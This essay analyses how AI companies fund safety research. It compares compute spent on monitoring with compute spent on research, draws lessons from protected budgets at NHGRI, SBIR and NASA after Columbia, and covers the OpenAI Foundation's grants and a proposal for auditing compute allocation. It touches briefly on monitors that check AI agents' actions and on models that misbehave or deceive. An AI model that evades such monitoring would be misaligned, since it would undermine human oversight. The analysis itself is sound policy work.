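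How much monitoring reduces safety research depends partly on which budget it comes from. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and allots 6 to safety. It must also monitor 20 units of inference, which takes 4 units. If the monitoring comes out of the safety budget, only 2 units are left for research. If the monitored work then doubles, monitoring will need 8 units, which is more than the whole safety budget. The company could truthfully report that its spending on safety had risen, even though its safety research had stopped.

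If the compute for monitoring each team's work comes out of that team's own allocation, safety researchers keep most of their compute but lose some, because they also run capable models with tools. If a safety team spent half its working compute on monitored inference, monitoring would add 10 per cent to the compute its work required, and the team could do about 9 per cent less with the same chips. Capability researchers would also lose compute to monitoring, and would lose a larger share if they used more monitored inference.

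Monitoring could also compete with research for executives' attention. After the Hugging Face break-in, the obvious purchases were better monitoring and stronger barriers around the models. Nathan Calvin warned against judging all safety work by whether it would have prevented that one incident. Roon thought monitoring was highly effective with current models but argued that only aligning the models would work in the end. An executive who has just approved a costly monitoring system may feel that the company has done its part, and be less willing to listen when the alignment team asks for chips.

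Monitoring may also help safety research by catching models misbehaving in ways nobody had predicted, which gives researchers material to study and a stronger case for funding. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured research systems first, while much of the work on Astra waited. The new security rules therefore probably helped safety research relative to capability research for a few weeks. That advantage would shrink as the other workloads resumed.

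Reporting safeguards and safety research separately would make crowding out visible. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) includes an invented disclosure that does this. It allocates 4 per cent of all compute to safeguard classifiers, 4 per cent to research that does not advance capabilities, and 64 per cent to capability research. Research that does not advance capabilities therefore gets about 6 per cent of research compute (4 of 68 points), similar to the share for safety at Anthropic. A company with this split could double its reported safety figure by including the classifiers.

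Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published both numbers for the same period. Anthropic left its classifiers out of the 6 per cent. According to IT之家, it reported that a system that checks AI agents' actions in advance blocked about 0.002 per cent of more than a billion decisions in August. That figure measures how often the system stepped in, not how much compute it used. OpenAI published the relative cost of its monitoring but no figure for alignment research.

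### Other companies

Comparable figures for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are hard to find, whether in compute, staff or money. Google's statement that its cloud business takes about half of its machine-learning compute doesn't show how much of the rest goes to safety researchers. Companies that did publish a safety share might also define safety research differently, and Anthropic acknowledges that comparing laboratories would require a common method and independent checks.

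*Frontier Lab Cost Structure*, a web page of outside estimates, describes safety research at Google DeepMind as part of the laboratory's general structure, with no separate budget line. It suggests that this makes funding more stable but less open to outside scrutiny. The claim about stability is plausible, since Google can pay for the laboratory out of its other profits, but the page gives no record of what safety teams received. Research on conglomerates gives some reason to doubt the claim, because parent companies have often cut small units far from the main business.

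The evidence on xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX, is even rougher. Mowshowitz wrote in August that SpaceX did not even have a safety team. That is one commentator's claim, and even if it is true, engineers elsewhere in the company could be running safeguards or doing some safety research.

A company could publish an estimate without a separate team or budget line. Anthropic sorted a week's use of its shared pool by purpose.

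## Protected budgets in public research: genome ethics, small-business grants and NASA safety

Anthropic is free to let its safety share fall, but some American research agencies have less freedom over their budgets. Congress requires the institute that led the Human Genome Project to spend at least 5 per cent of its budget on ethical and legal questions, and it has made large research agencies reserve a percentage for small companies. NASA had no fixed share for safety, but in 2003 the investigators of the Columbia space shuttle disaster told it to stop letting programmes pay the people who checked their safety.

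These arrangements protect different things. A rule can protect an amount, usually a percentage, or fix the base, which is the total that the percentage applies to. It can also protect independence, by giving the people who examine a programme money and authority that the programme doesn't control.

### A promise at a press conference

The Human Genome Project ran from 1990 to 2003 and produced the first sequence of human DNA. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, led the National Institutes of Health (NIH) part of the project. On 1 October 1988, a reporter's question at a press conference prompted him to set aside 3 to 5 per cent of the budget for the ethical, legal and social implications of genetics (ELSI), according to *Self-Critical Federal Science*. Watson later told the Academy of Achievement that he had named 3 per cent "without thinking", and that it was probably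 the wisest thing he had done in a decade.

His motives are disputed. Joy Boyer and Jean McEwen, who helped direct the programme from the 1990s, write in *Addressing Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* that people have long wondered whether he feared harm or wanted to protect the project's funding. The law professor Lori Andrews reported hearing him say that he had wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". Dolan, Lee and Cho repeat her account in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research* (2022).

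Like OpenAI's leaders in 2023, Watson made his promise before most of the resources had arrived, but over the next five years it became harder to break. The NIH genome centre, which became the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) in 1997, set aside 3 per cent at first and 5 per cent from 1991. The Department of Energy, its partner in the project, had planned no such share, but adopted 3 per cent after Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. In June 1993 Congress put NIH's share into law.

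The law, now in *Title 42* of the U.S. Code, requires the institute's director to make available "not less than 5 percent" for proposals on ethical and legal issues. The minimum does not apply in a year when the director certifies to one committee in each house of Congress that too few such proposals meet the legal standards for review.

Under this clause, the director does not have to fund bad proposals but must explain the shortfall to people outside the institute. With a similar clause, a safety team that has a fixed share of compute might not have to run mediocre experiments just to keep its chips.

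### Five per cent of which budget

The ELSI Research Planning and Evaluation Group's official *A Review and Analysis of the Ethical, Legal, and Social Implications (ELSI)* (2000) lists what both agencies spent. The table's last two columns compare NHGRI's spending with two totals from its *Funding History*, one for grants and contracts for outside researchers and the other for the whole institute.

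| Fiscal year | NHGRI spending on ELSI ($ million) | Energy Department spending on ELSI ($ million) | ELSI as a share of NHGRI's outside grants and contracts | ELSI as a share of NHGRI's whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | 1.5 | 0 | 2.6% | 2.5% |
| 1991 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 4.5% |
| 1992 | 5.1 | 1.8 | 5.1% | 4.9% |
| 1993 | 5.3 | 1.9 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 1994 | 5.1 | 1.9 | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| 1995 | 5.3 | 2.1 | 4.9% | 3.4% |
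| 1996 | 6.2 | 2.0 | 5.1% | 3.7% |
| 1997 | 7.0 | 2.3 | 5.0% | 3.7% |
| 1998 | 8.3 | 2.5 | 5.0% | 3.8% |
| 1999 | 10.6 | 2.6 | 4.8% | 3.8% |

ELSI spending stayed close to 5 per cent of outside grants and contracts while those grants and contracts more than doubled between 1993 and 1999. The programme's money therefore doubled too, without anyone having to argue for the increase. Dolan and colleagues put the share at between 5.1 and 5.4 per cent of the outside research budget from 2018 to 2021. NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024) reports a set-aside of $23.5 million for 2023, about fifteen times the 1990 figure before adjusting for inflation.

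The last column shows a weakness in the rule. Congress applied the 5 per cent to the money it appropriates for the institute's general purpose, which sounds like the whole budget. NHGRI applies it only to its extramural budget, which pays for research outside the institute. This made almost no difference in 1993 because the institute had no laboratories of its own, but its budget for in-house research then rose from nothing to $39.9 million in two years.

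If the minimum had applied to the whole budget from 1994 to 1999, it would have come to $56.8 million, but NHGRI spent $42.5 million, about a quarter less. The institute may still have complied with the law, since Congress wrote of "proposals", which suggests outside grants. The table also excludes the costs of an in-house bioethics office that the institute opened in 1996. But while the protected percentage stayed the same, it applied to a shrinking share of the institute's budget. OpenAI was even less clear about what total its 2023 pledge applied to.

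The legal minimum does not cover the Department of Energy, which ended its ELSI programme once the first genome sequence was complete. The department's part of the genome project was also ending, so the lack of a similar law may not be why the programme ended.

### What the money bought

Some genome scientists called the programme a "welfare program" for bioethicists, according to Boyer and McEwen. The early record partly supports this criticism. The planning group wrote that the grants' apparent lack of output was a major concern in the first few years. Many of those grants paid for conferences or highly conceptual projects, and some early work did no more than identify issues and start discussions. But neither agency had a system for collecting what researchers published after a grant ended, which is when most of them publish, so the true output was probably higher than it looked.

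Reviewers consistently gave ELSI proposals lower scores than other NIH proposals. The guaranteed money may have paid for weaker research. The planning group thought the reviewers were part of the problem, because a single proposal might combine genetics, law and anthropology, and NIH assembled a new panel for each round. Either way, many of the proposals would have lost an open competition against genetics proposals. Safety researchers could face the same problem if capability researchers judged their requests for chips.

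By 2008 the law had protected the programme's budget for fifteen years, but the programme still lacked a clear purpose. The ELSI Assessment Panel (2008) concluded that NIH had set it up "without any crisp, operational and compelling definition of its task". The panel described the programme as cut off from the rest of the institute, with no effective advisers and poor communication between its staff and senior leaders. Guaranteed money may have made it easier to leave these problems unresolved. If the programme had needed to win its budget every year, it would have faced more pressure to define its purpose, though it might have done so by choosing work that genome scientists liked.

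The critics were less right about the programme's effect on the science, at least from the mid-1990s. In 1995 it became clear that most of the material for the first human genome sequence came from one person. The scientists saw little problem because they had removed the donor's name. ELSI researchers pointed out that someone might later identify the donor, exposing the donor and their relatives to discrimination. The project then recruited more donors under a new consent procedure.

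ELSI researchers also challenged the assumption that scientists could reuse stored tissue without asking the donors if it carried no names. Recommendations published in 1995 called for researchers to go back for consent or get a waiver. Many scientists complained about the cost and delay, but the recommendations became the basis for much of current practice. Boyer and McEwen have an obvious interest in describing the programme as influential. Still, their examples include real burdens on scientists, who would have had little reason to accept them if the programme had been irrelevant.

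The early conceptual work took longer to have an effect. Boyer and McEwen credit it with laying a foundation for the law against genetic discrimination that Congress passed in 2008. NHGRI also lists ELSI research among the influences on the Supreme Court's 2013 ruling that naturally occurring genes cannot be patented. Neither result would have appeared in a 1995 review. A company that judged its safety research by each year's results could likewise undervalue early work, although it may not be able to wait eighteen years for results.

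### Money without independence

The programme's worst dispute was over control of its working group of outside experts. The group, which NIH and the Department of Energy had set up alongside the grants, ran task forces and proposed policies. Andrews became its chair in 1995. Early in 1996 Francis Collins, who had succeeded Watson, vetoed the group's plan for a collection of essays on behavioural genetics. Andrews resigned in February, complaining that the genome centre was interfering with the group's budget and public positions.

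Collins denied stopping the group from expressing opinions but said its autonomy needed some limits, because it was not a free-standing commission. The sociologist Troy Duster, who temporarily replaced Andrews, wanted the group to be autonomous. He also called it absurd to split the money 95 per cent for sequencing and 5 per cent for its social consequences, and suggested "50:50". Collins and his counterpart at the Department of Energy commissioned a review, which recommended restructuring the group. The remaining members resigned, and the group's work had ended by 1997.

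NHGRI's ELSI spending rose from $5.3 million to $7.0 million over the same two years. Congress had protected money for proposals, but the two agencies funded the working group from their administrative budgets. Someone who checked only the protected percentage would not have seen that the programme had lost its most independent part.

The grants were not independent of the institute either. Outside reviewers and an advisory council assess each proposal, but NHGRI's director makes the final decision. Boyer and McEwen recall that critics noticed the first list of research topics left out whether the genome project deserved so much money. Dolan and colleagues suspect that the institute may still give less priority to research with no clinical use, and suggest that a new review might find gaps in work critical of genome science.

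In 1992 a House committee recommended a separate commission, funded with part of the ELSI grant money, but the 1993 law left the money with the institute. Dolan and colleagues interpret what followed more favorably, saying that the working group's policy role passed to other bodies, such as a committee advising the health secretary. But they add that few of those bodies were truly independent of NIH's priorities.

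### The small-business share

The Small Business Innovation Research programme (SBIR) reserves federal research money for small companies. Agencies that spend at least $100 million a year on extramural research must take part, and those that spend at least $1 billion must also join a related programme for turning university and federal research into products. The Congressional Research Service (2020) counted eleven agencies in SBIR and five in the related programme. GAO's *Small Business Research Programs* (2014) reported that agencies had by then made more than 156,000 awards worth nearly $40 billion.

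The Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress, and its audits show how much can go wrong even when the required percentage is clear. *Federal Research*, GAO's testimony to Congress, noted that the SBIR requirement in the late 1990s was 2.5 per cent of an agency's extramural research budget. Programme officials believed they were meeting it, but some thought agencies were defining the budget differently.

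Another GAO report, *Federal Research* (1998), found that only two of the five agencies it reviewed had audited the budgets they applied the percentage to. One was the National Science Foundation, whose inspector general found over $100 million of wrongly included costs. At 2.5 per cent, these would have inflated the foundation's SBIR requirement by more than $2.5 million. This error helped small companies, so such mistakes do not always come from an agency trying to give away less.

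The minimum for small-business grants in fiscal year 2015 was 2.9 per cent, as ExecutiveGov reported. GAO found that eight of the nine agencies with usable data had met it. It could not judge the Department of Defense or the Environmental Protection Agency, because neither had submitted the required data. Defence has by far the largest research budget in the government, so the number of agencies that complied is a poor measure of how much of the money was spent in line with the rule.

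Much of the difficulty comes from timing. The law bases the requirement on what an agency obligates, or legally commits to spend, during the year. Agencies can't know that total until the year is over, and contracts can slip into the next year. According to SSTI, a non-profit group that follows technology policy, the Department of Defense instead reported what Congress had appropriated.

As a hypothetical example, suppose an agency must reserve 2.9% of its obligations for small companies. It expects to obligate $1 billion, so it sets aside $29 million. If it ends up obligating $1.1 billion, it should have set aside $31.9 million, so it misses the target by $2.9 million without having cut anything.

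Timing would matter much more in an AI company. If its compute grew at a constant percentage rate to four times its starting level over a year, and it reserved 5 per cent of its January compute for safety, safety would get only about 2.3 per cent of the year's total. The company could still describe this as 5 per cent, but the figure would be accurate only for January. To keep the share at 5 per cent, it would have to add chips to the safety allocation throughout the year.

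In 2015 GAO considered what would happen if the requirement applied to all of an agency's research, including work in its own laboratories. Some officials said this would be easier to administer. It would also increase the amounts owed and apply to more agencies, and other officials warned that they might have to cut in-house research and other outside grants. But an agency could no longer reduce the amount it owed by moving work in-house. The genome ethics programme would have had more money under such a rule.

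Congress made the Small Business Administration (SBA) responsible for overseeing the agencies, but GAO found that the SBA had not assessed whether the information it collected was good enough to analyse their calculations. The SBA had also failed to produce its required report to Congress for 2013.

In 1998, agencies also could not use SBIR money to run the programme, which ruled out paying staff who processed awards. This stops overheads from reducing the awards, but another budget has to pay for the staff and may not cover enough of them. The planning group found that NHGRI's ELSI programme had been severely understaffed for years. At the Department of Energy, one person ran the ELSI programme and two other programmes. If an AI company guaranteed its safety team chips but not enough people to use them, it could keep that promise and still produce very little safety research.

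### Who paid NASA's safety staff

NASA had an office for reliability and quality in the early 1960s, but the human space flight programme paid for it. By 1963 the office had disappeared from the organisation charts. For the next few years, the agency relied on what the Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) called a "loose federation" of contractors and project offices, which oversaw the risks of their own programmes. In 1967 a fire during a ground test killed three Apollo astronauts, and Congress created an outside safety panel.

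The space shuttle Columbia broke apart on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven people on board. A piece of insulating foam had damaged its wing during launch. The investigation board also found that the safety organisations supporting the shuttle still depended largely on the shuttle programme for money, which made it harder for them to act as independent advisers. Warwick, reporting on the findings, described a safety culture in which cost and schedule took priority over safety.

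The board wanted an independent technical authority with complete control over technical requirements and over waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA headquarters would directly fund this authority, which would have no responsibility for a programme's cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte said, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The board also wanted the safety office at headquarters to have its own resources and direct command of the shuttle's safety staff. It did not ask for a fixed share of NASA's budget.

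More money alone would not have solved the problem the board described, because a shuttle manager who doubled the safety staff's budget could still have halved it after an unwelcome warning. Under the board's plan, an engineer who thought the foam was dangerous could refuse a waiver, and the manager could neither overrule the refusal nor cut the engineer's budget.

The board wanted a permanent change because it expected people to become less careful over time. It had "no confidence" that renewed vigilance after the accident could keep the shuttle safe for more than a few years. OpenAI's leaders expanded monitoring after the Hugging Face break-in, and they could likewise relax it once the memory fades.

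NASA first gave the new authority to its chief engineer, who delegated decisions to senior specialists called technical warrant holders. It later routed the authority through the directors of its field centres, but kept the principle that a project should not pay the people who exercise technical authority over it. The change probably brought those people closer to the engineers whose work they judged. It may also have exposed them to more pressure, since a centre's director needs projects to keep the centre busy.

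Paying safety staff from headquarters also assumes that officials there want to hear bad news. According to *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight*, the board blamed the White House, Congress and NASA headquarters for "resource and schedule strains" that led to the accident. At an AI company, the equivalent reform would move the safety budget from the head of research to the chief executive. That would help if the chief executive were under less pressure than the head of research to release the next model, which may not be true. In 2026 OpenAI did the opposite, putting safety and research teams under one executive.

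### Amount, base and independence

| Arrangement | Amount | Base | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genome ethics programme | At least 5 per cent by law since 1993, with an exception for too few good proposals | Unclear in the law, and NHGRI counts only outside research | Weak, because the institute's director makes the final decision on grants |
| Small-business research | A minimum percentage by law, 2.9 per cent in 2015 | Defined in law, but agencies calculated it differently | Not the aim, and each agency runs its own programme |
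| Technical authority that the Columbia board proposed | No fixed share | Not needed | Strong within NASA, with money from headquarters and control over waivers |

A company would need different protections for different kinds of safety work. Researchers who study how a future model might deceive people need a steady supply of chips, because their work may not pay off for years, so a protected amount of compute suits them. People who decide whether a model is safe enough to release may need few chips, but they must be able to refuse without losing their jobs or their budget. At Anthropic's recent rate of spending, 5 per cent of compute would cost about $2 billion a year. An independent release team could cost much less to run, though a single refusal might delay a product by weeks.

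A programme can have one of these protections without the others. The genome programme kept its money while its advisers lost their platform. NASA's technical authority could stop a launch, but the board's recommendation did not set how much the agency had to spend on research into new dangers.

### Where the comparison with a company breaks down

The agencies answered to Congress. A genome director who disliked the 5 per cent minimum could not repeal it, and anyone could look up the budget. An AI company's leaders make their own pledge and keep the records private. The small-business audits suggest that even a legal requirement needs regular checking, so a voluntary pledge that outsiders cannot check is much less reliable.

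Competition is the other large difference. In 1998 a new company, Celera, set out to sequence the human genome faster than the genome project. The ethics share of NHGRI's outside grants barely moved, from 5.0 per cent that year to 4.8 per cent in 1999. That stability is less encouraging than it looks, because Congress raised the institute's budget sharply in 1999. Outside grants and contracts grew by about a third, so the institute could put more into both sequencing and ethics. The institute also had no customers to lose and could not go bankrupt if Celera finished first.

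An AI company that is short of chips has to take chips for safety research away from a product or a training run, while a rival that made no pledge can use all of its chips to compete. The genome programme did not face a choice like that in funding its $10.6 million ethics budget in 1999.

In 2003 NASA had no competitor for launching American astronauts, so missing a launch date could embarrass the agency but not lose the flight to a rival. Pressure over budgets and schedules still weakened its safety work. An AI company faces those pressures too, and can also lose customers to a rival while its safety team decides whether to object.

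## Moving safety work outside the firm

The technical authority that the Columbia board wanted would have had its own money but still been part of NASA. An AI company could go further and put safety research in a separate organisation, so that the company's leaders could not take back the researchers' chips in a bad quarter. But the researchers would need continuing funding from someone else, and they would still need the company's permission to study its unreleased models.

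Economists have studied both divisions that left conglomerates and independent firms that conglomerates absorbed.

### Divisions that left

In a spin-off, a parent company turns a division into a new public company and gives the shares to its own shareholders. No cash changes hands, so researchers can compare the same business under two ways of allocating capital. *Learning about Internal Capital Markets from Corporate Spinoffs* (Gertner, Powers and Scharfstein, 2002) makes this comparison for 160 spin-offs between 1982 and 1996, using up to three years of data before and after each one.

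They measured a unit's investment, *I*, by its capital spending as a fraction of its assets, and its prospects by its industry's *q*. Leaving out the controls, they estimated

*I* = *a* + *b* × *q* + *c* × *q* × *before*,

where *before* is 1 while the unit belongs to its parent and 0 afterwards. Investment therefore responds to prospects by *b* after the spin-off and by *b* + *c* before it. With controls for the profits of the unit and its parent, *b* was 0.026 and *c* was −0.018, so the response roughly tripled, from 0.008 to 0.026. Without those controls the change was not statistically significant.

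The improvement came from the 90 units whose business was unrelated to the parent's. When prospects in their industry improved by a typical amount, these units barely changed their investment while they had a parent, but once independent they raised it from about 8.7 to 9.7 per cent of assets. Relative to their industry, 24 of the 32 units in high-*q* industries increased investment, and 34 of the 54 in low-*q* industries cut it. The 70 units in related businesses showed no clear improvement.

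Gertner and colleagues warn against generalizing to all conglomerates, because parents with the worst allocation problems may be the most likely to spin off divisions. They also had to study capital spending, because few of the units had published what they spent on research. They could not tell whether investment improved because subsidies ended, because managers had stronger incentives, or because the new share price gave managers useful information. In *Efficiency of the internal capital markets and corporate spinoff decision*, Ahn found little evidence that divisions with a low *q* had been overinvesting or subsidized by other divisions, so the end of subsidies may not be the reason.

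These results are a warning for safety teams. Once independent, the units followed their commercial prospects more closely, and the unrelated ones with poor prospects tended to shrink. Their spending also began to follow their own profits. A safety laboratory that had to live on its own earnings would have very little to spend, so separation protects it only if its funder wants safety research for its own sake.

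*Corporate Spinoffs and Capital Allocation Decisions* (2016) reports that parent companies also allocate capital better after a spin-off, largely because managers can pay more attention to the remaining businesses. At an AI company that spun off its safety research, those would be products and capability research, so executives might manage both better but think less about safety research.

### Research that conglomerates absorbed

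The finance professor Amit Seru studied research directly. A conglomerate may buy firms that have already had their one big idea, in which case their research would have declined under any owner.

Seru (2014), in *Firm Boundaries Matter*, studied how being acquired affects a firm's research by comparing firms taken over in friendly mergers with firms whose agreed mergers fell through. Seru read news reports about each failed merger and kept only failures that seemed unrelated to the firm's research, such as deals that collapsed around the stock market crash of 1987. If chance decided which mergers went ahead, the firms whose mergers fell through show what would have happened to the acquired firms' research without a merger.

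Seru measured how much research a firm produced by counting its patents, and how novel that research was by the average number of later patents citing each one. Suppose, as an invented example, that patents averaged ten citations before the mergers, both at the acquired firms and at the targets whose mergers failed. If the average then fell to three at the acquired firms and nine at the failed targets, the merger would account for a loss of six citations, because the acquired firms would probably have lost one anyway.

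Novelty fell by about 60 per cent when the buyer was in a different business, and the loss was larger when the buyer already moved a lot of money between its divisions. Inventors did not leave the acquired firms at an unusual rate, but the average impact of the work by those who stayed fell by more than half.

Seru traces this to researchers slanting their reports because they fear losing their budget. Head office can't easily check claims about novel research, so it becomes reluctant to fund such work. If so, a safety team inside a company might keep its chips and still drift towards low-risk, easily explained experiments.

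The buyers seem to have noticed the problem, since they formed more alliances and joint ventures after the mergers. *Firm Boundaries Matter* also reports that conglomerates with more novel research tend to decentralise their research budgets. A company may therefore get some of the benefit of separation by letting in-house researchers control a budget.

Koh, Wang and You (2020) repeated the comparison with failed mergers and also found that acquired firms became less innovative. But they found that research productivity rose significantly after mergers, and that conglomerates innovated more than single-business firms while spending less on research. The advantage was greater when the divisions used related technologies or when senior executives coordinated their research.

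Safety and capability researchers work on the same models with the same chips, so they resemble related divisions more than unrelated ones. That weakens the argument for separating them, since the spin-off study found no clear gain for related units. Seru found a loss when independent firms were absorbed, which is more worrying for teams that stay inside but doesn't prove that an existing team would gain by leaving. Patent citations are also a poor guide to whether research prevents accidents.

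### The OpenAI Foundation

The largest fund that could pay for safety research outside an AI company belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI. *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025) explains that when the company restructured in October 2025, the Foundation kept control and received shares worth about $130 billion, with more to come if OpenAI's valuation reached a set level. By the end of that year, the shares were worth $140.2 billion and the Foundation had rights to another $26.8 billion, according to a *New York Times* report on its tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026).

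The OpenAI Foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and awarded about $41 million in grants that year, nearly all to community organisations. In March 2026 it promised at least $1 billion within a year, according to Fortune (2026). The Foundation's *Update on the People-First AI Fund* lists medical research, jobs, "AI resilience" and other programmes among the uses of that money. Wojciech Zaremba, who runs the resilience programme, wrote that the Foundation also expected to put $25 billion into resilience and medical research "in the years ahead".

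| Date | Amount | Purpose | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $40.5 million | 208 community organisations | Awarded |
| April 2026 | $100 million | Medical research | Announced |
| June 2026 | More than $130 million | AI resilience | Being finalised |
| September 2026 | More than $125 million | Public health and biology data | Announced |
| October 2026 | $50 million | 163 community organisations | Announced |
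| Early December 2026 | $1 billion | All programmes, over eight months | Approved, with several hundred million dollars paid |

The last row comes from IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026). The table shows that the Foundation approved the promised amount several months early, though it had yet to pay much of it. The approved total is about 0.6 per cent of the value of its stake at the end of 2025.

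Safety research gets only part of the resilience money. In *Resilience in the age of AI*, Zaremba divides the programme into defence against engineered pandemics, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people, but he does not say how much each will get. If model safety received a quarter of the $130 million, it would get about $33 million, close to the estimated cost of the compute that Anthropic's safety research used in one week of July. The programme may have grown since June, but on 1 October the OpenAI Foundation's home page still listed Zaremba's essay as its latest news on resilience.

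OpenAI's executives can't cancel these grants to pay for a training run, but the Foundation's board can, and it is not very independent of the company. At the time of the restructuring, most of the Foundation's directors, including Sam Altman, also sat on the company's board. Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, was still working there when the Foundation hired him. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that this governance structure has alarmed non-profit leaders and watchdogs more than anything else about the Foundation. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human ratings, joined the Foundation's board, which at least gives safety research an expert advocate there.

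The Foundation's wealth also depends on OpenAI's success. Suppose its directors thought OpenAI should delay a dangerous model, and the delay would cut the company's value by 10 per cent. The Foundation's shares would lose about $14 billion, more than a hundred times the resilience grants it was finalising in June. Its directors are supposed to put the mission first, but a delay would still leave them with less money for the Foundation's other work.

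This dependence has an advantage, because the Foundation's stake grows with OpenAI's value, while a fixed gift would shrink relative to the company's compute every year, much as the 2023 pledge did. If stronger models make OpenAI both more valuable and more dangerous, the Foundation will have more to spend when safety research matters most. It could sell shares to depend less on OpenAI, but it would miss some of that growth.

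Because the Foundation controls OpenAI, it could also tell the company to give outside researchers chips and early access to its models, which no ordinary donor can do. Zaremba promises neither chips nor early access. The OpenAI Foundation describes its model safety programme as support for independent testing, industry standards and basic research. Grantees could find all three hard to do well without access to the models.

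### Grants, cloud credits and new laboratories

AI companies have also given money directly, but in much smaller amounts. In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced an AI Safety Fund for outside researchers, which began with more than $10 million from the companies and several philanthropists. That December, OpenAI and former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI.

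OpenAI disbanded its Superalignment team five months later. A university researcher who had already received one of the grants could carry on, because the university had the money. Donors to a fund like this can refuse to pay for another round, but they can't easily take back money already granted. But this protects very little compute. At 2023 prices, $10 million would have rented 20,600 H100s, a fifth of OpenAI's fleet at the end of that year, for about a week.

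Some more recent company grants have funded non-technical work. In *New policy ideas for the Intelligence Age* (2026), OpenAI describes the 14 independent projects it chose in August 2026, which concern economic opportunity and society's resilience to AI.

The British government's AI Security Institute tried to supply compute as well as money. Its Alignment Project, launched in July 2025 with £15 million, had backing from other governments, charities and companies, including Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million, and Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud credits. A head of research at an AI company can't reassign those credits to a product. But the government could stop funding the project in a later budget, and the companies could decline to contribute again.

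Credits also lose value when chips are scarce. If a credit is worth a fixed number of pounds and rental prices rise by 30 per cent, it buys 23 per cent fewer chip-hours. A donor that promised chip-hours would bear that risk, though it could still deliver them on old chips or at inconvenient times. Neither kind of gift includes access to a company's strongest models, and Amazon could only give away models it had built.

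Some researchers have avoided donors inside the industry by founding their own laboratories. Ilya Sutskever started Safe Superintelligence in June 2024, a month after he left OpenAI, and the company raised $1 billion within three months. It has no chatbot business competing for its chips, but it intends to build superintelligence, so its safety researchers still share compute with people making models more capable. Its investors will also want a return eventually, and they can refuse to put in more money.

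The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio instead launched a non-profit, LawZero, in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. It has no shareholders and doesn't depend on a parent company's success. But even if it had spent all its money on compute at $2 per GPU-hour, it could have run only about 1,700 H100s for a year. An independent laboratory could raise enough money to build the strongest models, but it would then be an AI company facing the same decisions about how to use its chips.

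### Access to models and use of the results

An outside team can learn a good deal from models anyone can download, but it can study how a company's next model behaves during training only if the company gives it access. Some dangerous behaviour may appear there first. Even invited outsiders depend on the company's goodwill, as METR did when Anthropic redacted its report.

A team outside the company also hears less about the problems the company's engineers face, and it lacks the close contact with other teams that Jan Leike valued at OpenAI. It might spend a year on a method that doesn't fit the company's training system, and nobody inside would lose anything by ignoring it. The buyers in Seru's study sought outside partners because they wanted new products, but an AI company has less reason to seek a safety method that mostly benefits other people.

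Contracts can solve part of this. A separate laboratory, unlike a department, can sue the company for breaking a contract, and a court could make the company pay, so a contract would be a more credible commitment than a press release. It could require the company to supply a stated number of chip-hours each month, adjusted for chip quality, and to give the laboratory access to each new model before release. It could also set the payment due for late delivery and give the laboratory the right to publish after a security check.

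The contract would have to be worded carefully. If it requires access only "before release", the company might use a powerful model internally for months before giving the laboratory access. If it allows exceptions for security, the company will often be the only party that knows whether an exception is justified. The laboratory might also hesitate to sue the only firm that can give it the models it studies, particularly when the contract is about to expire. A long contract that either side could end only with several years' notice would make the laboratory less afraid of losing access.

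A contract can more easily secure access than make a company act on the laboratory's findings. The company could promise to answer each finding in writing, which would be easy but might change little. It could also promise not to release a model without the laboratory's approval. That would give the laboratory the kind of power the Columbia board wanted for NASA's engineers, and few companies would give it to people they can't dismiss.

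## Auditing a compute share

If a company promises a share of its compute to its own researchers, outsiders can't count the chips, and the researchers may not know the company's total. To check the promise, someone would have to inspect the company's records of how it used its chips. A separate laboratory with a contract for chip-hours, by contrast, would know whether it had received them.

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean proposed a way to audit how a company divides its compute, which they call verified compute allocation disclosure. They mainly want to use it for "pacing" (deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI), to check that a company has limited its capability research. The same records could show whether a company had kept a promise of compute to its safety researchers.

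### From chip logs to a published figure

The company would start by logging every job on its chips, including the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the log would also hold the code and data, with links to any jobs or AI agents that the job started. Without those links, an agent assigned to a safety project could launch an experiment for another team and the log would still count it as safety. For customers' jobs, the company would keep the text of each exchange, except where it had promised the customer not to store it. Auditors would have less evidence in those cases.

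The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. Suppose the safety team has 1,000 old chips and the capability team has 1,000 new ones that are four times as fast. Safety has half the chips but only a fifth of the compute. No single conversion rate suits every job, because a new chip may be four times as fast at one task and only twice as fast at another. Larsen and Dean would make companies publish their rates, because a company that could quietly change them could raise safety's reported share without reallocating any chips.

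Next, AI systems and human reviewers would sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company would also estimate how much compute was idle because chips were broken, held as spares or not yet in service. Larsen and Dean illustrate the result with an invented company, before and after it limits capability work to a fifth of its compute:

| Use of compute | Before the limit | After the limit |
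|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer work that the company later trains on | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer work | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguards | 4% | 11% |
| Research that does not advance capabilities | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

The first two rows add up to the capability total, which falls from 66 to 20 per cent. Customer work belongs in that total if the company trains on it, because it then helps produce the next model.

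The company would publish these figures regularly, perhaps every two weeks, so a single unusual week like the one Anthropic reported in July would matter less. It would also publish an estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of perhaps 30 research projects it had classed as not advancing capabilities. It would choose the projects at random, giving those that used more compute a higher chance.

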